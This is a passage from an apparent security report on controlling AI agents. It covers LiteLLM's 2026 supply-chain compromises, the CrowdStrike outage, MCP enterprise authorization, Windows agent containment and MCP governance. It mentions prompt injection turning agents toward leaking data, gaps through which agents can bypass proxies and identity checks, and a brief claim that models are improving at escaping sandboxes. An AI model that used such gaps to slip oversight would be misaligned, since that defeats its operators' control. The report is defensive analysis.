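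Model Context Protocol presents the visibility of handles to the model as an advantage, because the model can pass them from one tool to another. Kale's concern is still reasonable. The duty isn't entirely new, since a careless server could also have accepted a stolen session number, but that number travelled in a header the model had no need to read.

Kale's other example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server send an interactive page for the host to display. An attacker could store a harmful script in a record, and the script would run when another user's host displayed that record. The host shows such pages in a sandbox, which limits the damage. A gateway might filter out some of these scripts, but only the host can confine the rest.

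### Flaws in the gateway's own checks

There is little public data on how many attacks gateway policies stop in everyday use, but there is better data on gateways that would let almost anyone in. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 gateways on the public internet, all running LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway for language models, which also handles MCP tools. Nearly 300 of them (9.6%) either required no login or accepted a default master key. Anyone who found one could at least have run AI models at the owner's expense.

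LiteLLM's software also had flaws in several of the steps that a request passes through. Wiz found that the MCP component could accept an invented token as a valid login, and confirmed this on hundreds of public gateways. Another flaw was in the guardrails, the checks that LiteLLM runs on the content of requests. Administrators can write their own guardrails in code, and a logged-in attacker could use this feature to take full control of the machine.

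LiteLLM had already fixed a flaw in the code that verifies callers' keys that let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. In March 2026 the company disclosed that some guardrails could copy callers' keys into the logs in readable form, where anyone with access to the logging system could see them. Each check a gateway performs adds code that handles secrets, so adding checks can create new ways to expose them.

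### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is also a Python library that gives programs a common way to call many companies' models. Developers install it from PyPI, either directly or as a dependency of another package. In March 2026 attackers gained access through a security tool and used LiteLLM's PyPI package to distribute malicious code.

The tool was Trivy, an open-source scanner for known flaws in software. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a malicious release on 19 March. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so projects that used the label of an older version could also receive the malicious code.

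LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy whenever it built its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three mistakes that turned this into a compromise of LiteLLM itself: the build did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing releases. As a result, Trivy could read the key to LiteLLM's PyPI account, even though it only needed to read the code.

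Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) gives clock times for the attack, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives durations. Counting those durations from the first upload produces this sequence:

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 with the stolen key |
| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8, which runs the malware whenever Python starts |
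| 11:48 | Researchers at FutureSearch discover the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public warning on GitHub with spam and use stolen maintainer accounts to close it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, which stops new downloads |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |

The attack was discovered partly by luck. LiteLLM version 1.82.8 started its malware by launching another copy of Python, which launched the malware again, and the copies multiplied until a researcher's machine crashed. Without this bug, the thieves might have had much longer before anyone noticed. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the package was malicious.

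### How long it lasted and how many it reached

Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff repeat this figure. PyPI puts the total at 2 hours and 32 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours and puts the quarantine at around 13:38.

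LiteLLM's forty-minute figure cannot be right if the other times are even roughly correct, because forty minutes after the first upload was 11:19, when nobody had yet reported the malware. PyPI's figure is probably the best, since PyPI received and quarantined the package. LiteLLM also advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but treating 16:00 as the end of the exposure would more than double its length.

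PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions while they were available. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would have produced nearly 260,000 installs in that time. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version automatically, which accounts for the difference. Most of the other installs were presumably pinned to an earlier version and were safe.

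The number of victims is still unknown. Automated builds inflate download counts, but a single download could also have ended up in a program that a company copied to many machines.

### Why thieves wanted this package

The malware searched for cloud logins, database passwords and the keys administrators use to reach other machines, and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. A program that calls many AI companies usually has a key for each of them nearby, and a gateway may have an entire company's keys. A LiteLLM user therefore almost certainly has something worth stealing, whereas malware in a random Python package might find nothing valuable on most machines.

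However, the March attack did not compromise most gateways. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components and did not install the malicious package. LiteLLM's own hosted service was also unaffected. The people at risk had installed the package from PyPI without fixing its version. In some cases, an agent framework or MCP server they used had installed it for them.

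LiteLLM changed its keys, brought in Google's security firm Mandiant and stopped releasing new versions until 30 March. It separated the steps of its build and began signing its container images so users could check where they came from. It also adopted trusted publishing for its PyPI releases.

### The second compromise

These changes did not prevent another malicious release on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.

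On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. LiteLLM had given the agents a GitHub token so they could propose code changes, and the token belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation. That token gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then took tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights, as well as keys to other internal systems.

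One control stopped the attacker at first. The attacker could not get approval to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a malicious repository, but then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to publish fixes faster, LiteLLM had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway.

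LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malware, so the signature was genuine. PyPI blocked the package after about an hour and 43 minutes, but the container images stayed up for nearly another hour while the company woke the people who could remove them. This time the official public images were infected too, though LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were not affected. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware also stole the AI companies' keys stored in LiteLLM, which a gateway is meant to protect.

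*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads and reports that, within four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

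In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored key to sign its releases. The new method ties each signature to the identity of the build process, so there is no signing key to steal. It would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the build process. Cancelling the exposed key in May would have blocked this route, and giving the agents a token that could only propose changes might have blocked it too.

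### The CrowdStrike outage

A security product can also do great damage without leaking anything. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed what Microsoft estimated were 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can monitor more activity and is harder to switch off, but an error can crash the whole machine.

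At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its customers a new file of detection rules. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the new rules used 21 pieces of information, while Falcon, the software on customers' machines, supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked rule files before release had approved this one because it was written as if Falcon would supply all 21.

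CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many machines kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which are the organisations most likely to buy this kind of protection.

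Both companies' updates came through a channel that customers trusted, and withdrawing them did not undo the harm. But an attack that steals secrets is harder to notice than an outage and has no clear end. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes and ended when staff had repaired the machines. LiteLLM's users could go on working normally while thieves used their keys, and each victim had to work out which keys the malware could have reached and replace them all.

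AI gateways also have outages. In April 2026 LiteLLM's gateway could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds when it lost contact with its database, and monitoring systems then shut it down because it had stopped responding. In September one large customer's gateways crashed in two waves when a faulty record of failed requests used up their memory. Other customers ran the same code, but the crashes required both repeated failures by an AI company's service and the loss of a separate storage system. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines without any such local trouble, so its customers went down together.

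### Staged updates

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent rule files to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to wait. It now releases these files in stages too, and customers can decide when to accept them. Microsoft requires security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually. It has also been developing ways for their products to run outside the kernel, and a recovery feature that lets Windows fetch a repair when it cannot start normally.

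If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works well against crashes because they are easy to notice, but it is weaker against theft, which the first users may not notice. An installer set to ignore Python packages less than three days old, a delay of the kind PyPI recommends, would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases.

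Slow updates also leave known flaws open for longer. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that AI agents can now use a public fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. LiteLLM therefore gives fixes for its most severe flaws to some organisations privately before publishing them. This gives those organisations more time, but everyone else keeps running software with a flaw that a growing number of people know about. If details leaked from the private group, the remaining users would be worse off than after a public release, because they would have no fix to install.

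### Fail open or fail closed

A company also has to decide what its gateway does when one of its checks breaks. If the service that looks for prompt injections stops responding, the gateway can fail open, letting calls through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing them until the service recovers. LiteLLM added a setting in *v1.83.3-stable* that lets requests continue when a guardrail fails.

A gateway that fails closed refuses calls whenever a check is down. A check that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If every call must pass five such checks, each hosted separately and failing at different times, the gateway refuses calls for about 44 hours a year. Failing open avoids this downtime but gives attackers a reason to break the check, perhaps by sending it more text than it can handle. The Falcon software could have failed open by skipping the faulty rule and leaving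 Windows running with somewhat weaker protection. For most of the affected companies, that would have been far better than a crash.

The choice can vary by tool. When its scanner is down, a gateway could still allow calendar searches but block payments and deletions. The new MCP headers let it apply this rule without reading the message. Searches are not entirely safe, because a calendar entry can contain hostile instructions, but the agent can do less harm if the gateway blocks the tools that could carry them out.

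### Short-lived keys and separate gateways

A key that expired after a month would have been useless to the October attacker, who entered more than four months after LiteLLM exposed the key. Monthly expiry would have helped much less against the theft that followed, because someone was testing stolen logins within hours. Keys that last an hour would give a thief little time, unless the malware stayed on the machine and kept stealing new ones. They also require a service that issues replacements all day. If that service fails, agents lose access as their keys expire, so the company has added another system that everyone depends on.

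Dividing the keys among several gateways limits the damage from one theft. If a company with 20 departments gives each its own gateway, with only that department's keys, a stolen administrator's key exposes one department instead of all 20. But someone has to update each gateway and check its settings, and investigators have to combine 20 sets of records to follow an attack across the company. The company would probably also have more break-ins, each much smaller, as in the earlier example of ten designs.

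Separate gateways don't protect against a malicious release if they all run the same software and install the release on the same day. Instead of paying for expertise in several products, the company could use one product and update each department on a different day, with an exception for urgent security fixes. A release like LiteLLM's in October would then expose only the first department's keys, provided somebody discovered the problem before the other departments updated.

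## Central permission through company logins and Windows

A gateway checks an agent's calls as they pass through it. A company can also decide whether an agent may connect to a tool in the first place, using the login system that already controls which applications its employees may open. Okta and the MCP project have built this into the protocol, and Microsoft is adding related checks to Windows. These are the strongest working examples supporting the claim that a shared layer makes agents easier to control.

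### One rule instead of 3,600 grants

In standard MCP, every employee authorises every server individually, on a consent screen. If 300 employees each use 12 servers, they make 3,600 grants. The number doubles if they all use two hosts, such as Claude and VS Code, because each host needs its own grant. As Model Context Protocol explains, security staff have no central record of who granted what, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool.

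The protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. An administrator writes one rule, for instance that members of the sales group may use 12 specified servers, and new members have access from their first login. Each host still receives a separate token for each server, so the number of tokens doesn't change, but the company reviews one decision instead of 3,600.

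A mistake in that rule also affects all 300 people at once. If an administrator accidentally lets the sales group edit a database it should only read, every salesperson's agent can edit it, and nobody sees a consent screen. *Inside the ID-JAG* (WorkOS, 2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, points out that without this screen users lose a chance to notice a problem and decline. But *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) argues that people who see too many of these screens approve them blindly. The Cyberhaven employee who let an attacker publish a malicious Chrome extension did so on a genuine consent page. One administrator who reviews 12 servers carefully will probably catch more problems than 300 people who each click through 12 screens.

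### From the login to the tool call

Suppose an employee asks Claude to find a message in the company's chat service.

1. The employee logs in to Claude through the identity provider, with a second proof of identity if the company requires one. Claude keeps a signed record of the login.
2. Claude sends this record to the identity provider and asks to reach the chat service. The identity provider checks the administrator's rules. If they allow the connection, it returns a signed assertion that is valid for that service only. If they don't, Claude gets an error.
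3. Claude presents the assertion to the chat service's authorisation service, which checks it and issues an access token.
4. Claude calls the chat service's tools with this token until it expires.

The employee only has to log in. The rules can depend on the employee's group, role and host. In an example from the specification, engineers can read source code from their editor but not change it, while the marketing team can edit internal documents. The identity provider can also grant a narrower scope than the host requested.

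*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) defines the format of the assertion. Each of the assertion's main fields guards against a particular abuse.

| Field | What it contains | What checking it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The identity provider that signed the assertion | One customer's provider vouching for another customer's staff |
| Subject | A stable identifier for the employee | Access to the wrong person's account |
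| Audience | The one authorisation service that may accept it | Using an assertion meant for the chat service at the payroll service |
| Client | The host that will act for the employee | Another program using a stolen assertion |
| Scope | The permitted actions | Editing with permission only to read |
| Expiry | The time after which it is invalid | Using an old assertion |

A service with many corporate customers has to check the issuer especially carefully, because each customer has its own identity provider and a dishonest administrator at one customer could create a user with someone else's email address. The service therefore needs a separate list of trusted providers for each customer. As WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) explains, it must reject an assertion from any provider not on that customer's list, even if the signature is valid.

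The service also has to match the employee to an existing account. If it relied on email addresses alone, a new J. Smith might get the files of a former J. Smith who had the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* recommends using the stable identifier first, and email only to find accounts that existed before the company adopted the extension. It leaves the details to each service's developers, who could make the same mistakes independently. This has already happened in MCP servers, where unrelated developers failed to check web addresses.

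### Adoption by late 2026

*Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the extension. Parecki directs identity standards at Okta, whose Cross App Access product uses the same method. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and in August 2026 it was still the only one that worked with Claude.

VS Code released a preview of the feature in June, and Anthropic made it generally available to Claude's business customers on 24 August. By then ten services in Claude's directory supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. These are popular products, but they make up only about 1% of the directory's 950 or so servers. Others may have joined since. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* names HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow among the first customers. Ramp connected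 2,000 employees.

The extension works only if the identity provider, the host and the service all support it, which slows adoption. The assertion format is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, has added experimental support, but its developers advise against using the feature in production.

In November 2026 Okta began accepting tokens from other identity providers that support the method, including Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026). A company that buys another could then let the new employees' agents into its applications without moving everyone to one login system. This makes customers less dependent on a single supplier. But an intruder who controls the acquired company's identity provider might then also obtain tokens for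 the parent's applications. The parent can reduce this risk by limiting which of its applications the acquired company's agents may reach.

### When an employee leaves

With individual consent, the company has to cancel a departing employee's grants at 12 separate services. If 30 of the 300 employees leave in a year, that makes 360 cancellations, and any that staff miss may leave access open. With central permission, the company makes only one change per departing employee, at the identity provider.

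Model Context Protocol says that this takes effect immediately, which is true for new assertions because the identity provider will refuse to issue them. But the service doesn't contact the identity provider when it checks access tokens, so a token it has already issued normally works until it expires. A host could also redeem an assertion just before it expires, so the longest possible delay is the lifetime of the assertion plus the lifetime of the access token.

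In an example from Parecki and colleagues, the assertion lasts five minutes and the access token 24 hours, so a former employee's agent could keep working for just over a day. In a test with Okta, Amazon Web Services set both to five minutes. After the testers removed a user's permission, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and the existing tokens expired in less than five minutes, according to Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026). In theory, access could have continued for up to ten minutes after the removal. The extra exchanges added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

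It is less clear who can choose the shorter lifetimes. Anthropic says administrators can shorten the life of access tokens, but WorkOS tells service developers that setting it is up to them. If WorkOS is right, a company that uses 12 services may have 12 different delays, and access to all of them ends only after the longest one.

### The Windows registry and proxy

Central permission through a login system determines whether an agent may connect. The Windows proxy for MCP also checks and records the calls that follow. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), the proxy identifies the host, applies the user's and company's rules, and logs each interaction, whether the server is local or remote. The feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Windows asks for consent the first time an agent requests sensitive information, such as the user's files. Administrators can disable local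 or remote servers on all the company's computers and set a minimum level of security.

Microsoft planned to require servers in the Windows registry of agent tools to have signed code, undergo security testing and keep their tool definitions unchanged while running. Fixed definitions would stop a server from showing a harmless description during approval and a malicious one later, but they wouldn't stop a server whose description was malicious from the start.

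The security company Origin reverse-engineered the preview. Its *ODR* (2026) found that when a developer registers a server, Windows changes the server's launch settings so that a host starts the proxy instead of the server. The proxy then examines the program that called it, including that program's certificate and parent process. It rejects certain general-purpose programs, such as Command Prompt and PowerShell, as hosts. Next it checks whether the server may run in the way requested and whether this user may use it.

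The server runs under a separate Windows account, so it cannot open the user's files without explicit permission. This is a large improvement, because a local MCP server can usually do anything the user can. But the developer must package the server in a particular Windows format to get the full protection.

### Containment beneath the protocol

An agent can also do harm without calling an MCP tool. Suppose a hostile web page gets a coding agent to write a short program that uploads a customer list. The program never contacts an MCP server, so the proxy has nothing to check.

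In June 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers, a set of tools for containing agents in the operating system, whatever protocol the agents use (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). A developer specifies which files and websites an agent's code may reach, and Windows enforces those limits while the code runs. The agent can't upload the customer list to the attacker's website unless the policy allows access to both.

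Windows offers two forms of isolation in the early preview. Process isolation restricts a single program and suits coding agents, which need to run quickly. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account and keeps it away from the user's desktop and clipboard. It also lets administrators distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

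Containment depends on a good policy. A coding agent usually needs to reach GitHub, for example, so hostile text might make it publish the company's customer list there. The isolation itself could also have a flaw, which would expose every agent that relied on it. Microsoft acknowledges that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and plans a stronger version that runs each agent in a small virtual machine.

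### Evidence of benefit

There is little evidence of benefit beyond statements from the companies that sell these systems and from their customers. Ramp's experience with 2,000 employees shows that central permission can work at that scale and spare new staff a queue of approvals, but not that it prevents attacks. The test with Okta measured how quickly access ended, but Amazon, which sells the service the agent ran on, conducted the test.

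Origin's work is the best independent evidence about the Windows system. Origin confirmed that the proxy identifies hosts, applies rules and isolates servers, but did not measure how many attacks the system stops.

Ngiam, writing for the MCP software company MintMCP, cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. This figure alone doesn't show that the controls help, because organisations without an incident may have lacked them just as often. IBM also wasn't testing this extension. A better study would compare similar companies before and after they adopted it, counting the former employees who still had access and the unapproved connections auditors found.

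### Permission to connect is not permission for every action

The identity provider can control whether a finance agent may use the email service, but not whether a particular email contains the payroll. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* notes that companies still need separate controls for what an agent does once it has access to a system.

The audit record has the same gap. Model Context Protocol promises "one auditable trail across every connector", but according to the extension's own security notes, which WorkOS quotes, the identity provider does not see the traffic between host and server. After a leak, the record could show an investigator that an agent got access to the email service at 9:00, but not that it sent the payroll to a stranger at 9:03.

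Defenders of central permission can reply that it still limits the damage. An agent with a read-only token can't delete anything, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. In Amazon's arrangement, the tools also apply the employee's permissions, so the agent can't do more than the employee could. This helps less when the employee has broad permissions. If a finance director is allowed to open the payroll and send email, an agent working for the director may do both, even after hostile text has taken it over.

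Other controls can check individual actions. A gateway can read the contents of a call, and the Windows proxy can at least refuse and record it. Okta has begun to add such checks. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) describes a gateway that monitors what agents do and decides in real time whether to allow it. The gateway would fill much of the gap in the records. But a company that bought both Okta's login product and its gateway would depend on Okta for each call as well as each login, so a failure at Okta could do more damage.

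### Agents that take no part

A browser can check a website's certificate on every secure connection without the site owner's agreement. Neither the identity provider nor the Windows registry can check every connection this way. As Origin points out, developers do not have to register their MCP servers with Windows. A host can start an unregistered server directly, and its calls to that server will bypass the proxy.

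Company logins have similar gaps. The extension doesn't cover servers that require no login, because they never request a token. Teams also run agents without registering them with the identity provider. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* says of agents on Amazon's platform: "You simply cannot govern a Bedrock agent you never issued." Even registered agents can act through a command line or a browser where the user is already logged in. Nobody seems to have measured what share of agents' actions takes these routes.

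Companies can close some of these gaps.

| Gap | What a company can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An employee connects through the old consent screen | Require the connector to use the identity provider | Services that don't support the extension |
| A host does not support the extension | Let a gateway carry out the exchanges for it | Hosts that bypass the gateway |
| An employee uses an unapproved remote server | Block its web address | Servers on the employee's own machine |
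| An agent uses a command line | Contain the agent in Windows | Harmful actions that the policy allows |
| An agent uses ordinary programs through the screen | Give it a separate, monitored desktop | Mistakes inside the programs it may use |

Posta, Pathan and Kobler describe a gateway that performs the exchanges for hosts that lack the feature in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*. Microsoft offers a tool that uses web addresses to block employees' access to unapproved MCP servers, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra Tightens Identity Governance As AI and Shadow IT Risks Grow* reports a public preview of an MCP firewall.

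With enough of these measures, a company could cover most of what agents do on the computers it manages. But this would be far from a single control point, because the company would need products from several suppliers and administrators to keep all the products' rules consistent. Small companies and individuals, who often have no administrator, would benefit much less.

### The identity provider as a target

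An intruder who took over a company's identity provider could approve connections to every service that trusts it. At a company with 300 employees and 12 such services, the intruder could open all 3,600 connections without any employee seeing a consent screen. A breach at the login supplier Okta has already affected its customers.

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to Okta's customer support system. An Okta employee had logged in to a personal Google account on a work laptop, and the password for a support-system account had been saved to that Google account. Okta concluded that the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

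The intruder opened files belonging to 134 of Okta's more than 18,000 customers. Some of these files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had uploaded to help Okta investigate faults, and they contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in. The intruder used the tokens to hijack sessions at five customers, including 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, which made convincing phishing emails easier to write.

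1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and BeyondTrust did so on 2 October. Okta searched its logs for two weeks without finding the cause. It was looking for files opened through a support case, but the intruder had opened files from a separate tab, which produced a different type of record. Okta had the central record that advocates of a control point want, but it found the intrusion there only after BeyondTrust, a customer, supplied a suspicious internet address.

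The breach also caused harm after Okta closed it. Cloudflare replaced most of the credentials that might have leaked but missed one token and three service accounts. In November, an attacker used them to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and source-code system.

Central permission for agents may add less risk than it first appears to, because companies already depend on their identity providers. An intruder who controls one can usually log in as an employee and open the same applications without any agent. The 2023 intruder never entered Okta's main login service, and stole files from less than 1% of its customers. Central permission also lets a company cut off a stolen account from every participating service at once. Doing the same across 3,600 separate grants could take days.

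This is a good argument for using the identity provider, but agents change the risk. An intruder with an employee's password still has to find the valuable files in each application, while an agent connected to 12 services could search them all in minutes. Companies can reduce the danger by requiring physical security keys for administrators, requiring a second person's approval before a rule changes, and giving agents narrower scopes than their users have.

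Short-lived tokens make an outage more serious, as a gateway's short-lived keys do. If assertions and access tokens both last five minutes, every agent that relies on them could lose its tools within ten minutes of the identity provider failing.

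## Who controls the standard

MCP's maintainers added a feature to the protocol that lets a company's login system decide which tools its agents use, and they can change or retire that feature. The foundation that now holds MCP has more than 300 members, but eight maintainers still decide what the protocol contains, and either of two lead maintainers can overrule the rest.

### The foundation and its members

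On 9 December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which also supports Linux and many other open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and Block contributed an agent called goose.

The Agentic AI Foundation's dues depend on membership level, according to its price list. The prices below are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

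| Level | Dues | Influence over the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, at most eight members | $350,000 | One guaranteed board seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected board seat that all Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Nominations to some committees |
| Associate, for non-profits, universities and governments | Free | No vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation launched with eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). No Platinum places remain. Total membership grew from 146 in February 2026 to 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

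The governing board decides how to spend the money, whom to recruit and which new projects to accept. Its chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member reviews proposed projects. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, quotes Melvin Carvalho's comment on a web standards mailing list that this "looks like a pay for access model".

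A board seat doesn't give its holder a vote on the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced at the handover that each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction and that the same people would continue to make decisions about MCP.

### Who decides what MCP contains

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other Core Maintainers. Under its governance rules, the Core Maintainers vote on changes, and a Lead Maintainer can veto any decision. The Lead Maintainers also appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers.

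Maintainer seats belong to individuals, who keep them when they change jobs. The Model Context Protocol project chose this arrangement to "prevent capture by any single organization". But the rules don't limit how many maintainers one company may employ. Soria Parra works for Anthropic, and so does Delimarsky, according to Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026). Core Maintainer Paul Carleton also works there. Of the others, Clare Liguori works for Amazon Web Services and Nick Cooper for OpenAI. Cooper also sits on the Agentic AI Foundation's board, according to its *Governing Board* page.

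Anthropic employees therefore still have final authority over a protocol that Anthropic no longer owns. The other maintainers cannot easily change this, because only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. An amendment then needs approval from both two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the Linux Foundation company that holds the project.

Lead Maintainers have to explain their decisions publicly, and a veto that served only Anthropic would give its competitors a reason to leave. So far the companies have worked together. In January 2026 MCP added an extension for interactive pages that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed jointly, and ChatGPT, Claude and VS Code all support it. The companies were already cooperating before the handover to the foundation, although Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance for this collaboration. The Model Context Protocol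 project's index dates the proposal to 21 November 2025, more than two weeks before the handover.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but the Core Maintainers decide whether to accept it. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* normally require a working group of contributors to sponsor the proposal, and the author must build a working prototype. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to accept proposals, reject them or send them back for more work. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text. If the change affects how programs behave, someone must also write an automated test that checks whether a program follows the new rule. The official SDKs don't have to support the change before it becomes final.

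A proposal becomes dormant if it has no sponsor within 180 days. The maintainers also publish a roadmap with five priority areas, and proposals outside them face "a longer queue and a higher bar" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Much of the maintainers' power therefore lies in choosing what to consider first. A company with spare engineers can join the working groups and build prototypes, which a volunteer may struggle to do.

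### What changed in July 2026

The specification of 28 July 2026 is the largest revision since MCP's launch. Its biggest change was removing sessions, which had required companies running many copies of a server to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies access to shared session records. Large services are cheaper and more reliable without this extra work.

The maintainers removed sessions without first marking them as deprecated (due for removal). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal among the changes from the previous revision, which was only eight months older. Maintainers had been discussing a stateless protocol since June 2025, so the change was not a surprise, but developers whose servers relied on sessions had to redesign those servers to support the new version.

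The same release introduced a policy of giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. The policy covers several features that still work but that new software should avoid. According to Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, the maintainers wanted to retire one of these, called sampling, because it lets a server ask the host's language model to write text, which makes it harder to work out whom to trust. Another lets programs register themselves automatically with a login service. Its replacement identifies each program by a web address where the service can read about it.

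The notice period was not clear for every feature. The Model Context Protocol project's release announcement gives HTTP+SSE, an older way of connecting to remote servers, another year. But *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) allows its removal three months after the policy became final, because it had already been marked as deprecated in the specification for more than a year.

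The July revision shows that eight people can redesign the protocol's core and persuade companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft to support the result. It also shows that their power is limited, because old servers keep working after they publish a new specification, and clients that still support the old version can keep using those servers. Browser makers, by contrast, can cut off a certificate authority by updating their browsers.

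### One security fix from proposal to use

The July revision also tightened the rules for logging in to remote servers. One new rule protects against a mix-up attack, in which a client sends a login code to the wrong place. Suppose a user wants to connect to an MCP server without knowing it is malicious, and also has an account with a bank that offers its own MCP server.

1. The malicious server tells the client to use a login service that the attacker runs.
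2. The attacker's service redirects the user to the bank's real login page, and the user logs in.
3. The bank sends the client a one-time code.
4. The client still believes it is dealing with the attacker's service, so it sends the code there.
5. The attacker exchanges the code at the bank for access to the user's account.

MCP already required clients to send a secret with the code. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) explains that this requirement prevents someone who intercepts only the code from using it. In a mix-up attack, though, the client gives the attacker both the code and the secret.

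*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed a fix that the internet's standards body had published in 2022. The login service includes its address, called the issuer, when it sends the code. The client compares the issuer with the address it recorded before the user logged in. In the example, the client recorded the attacker's address but receives the bank's, so it stops.

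Lauber proposed the rule on 25 March 2026. The Core Maintainers accepted it on 5 May, and it became part of the current specification on 28 July, 125 days after the proposal. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new specification that day.

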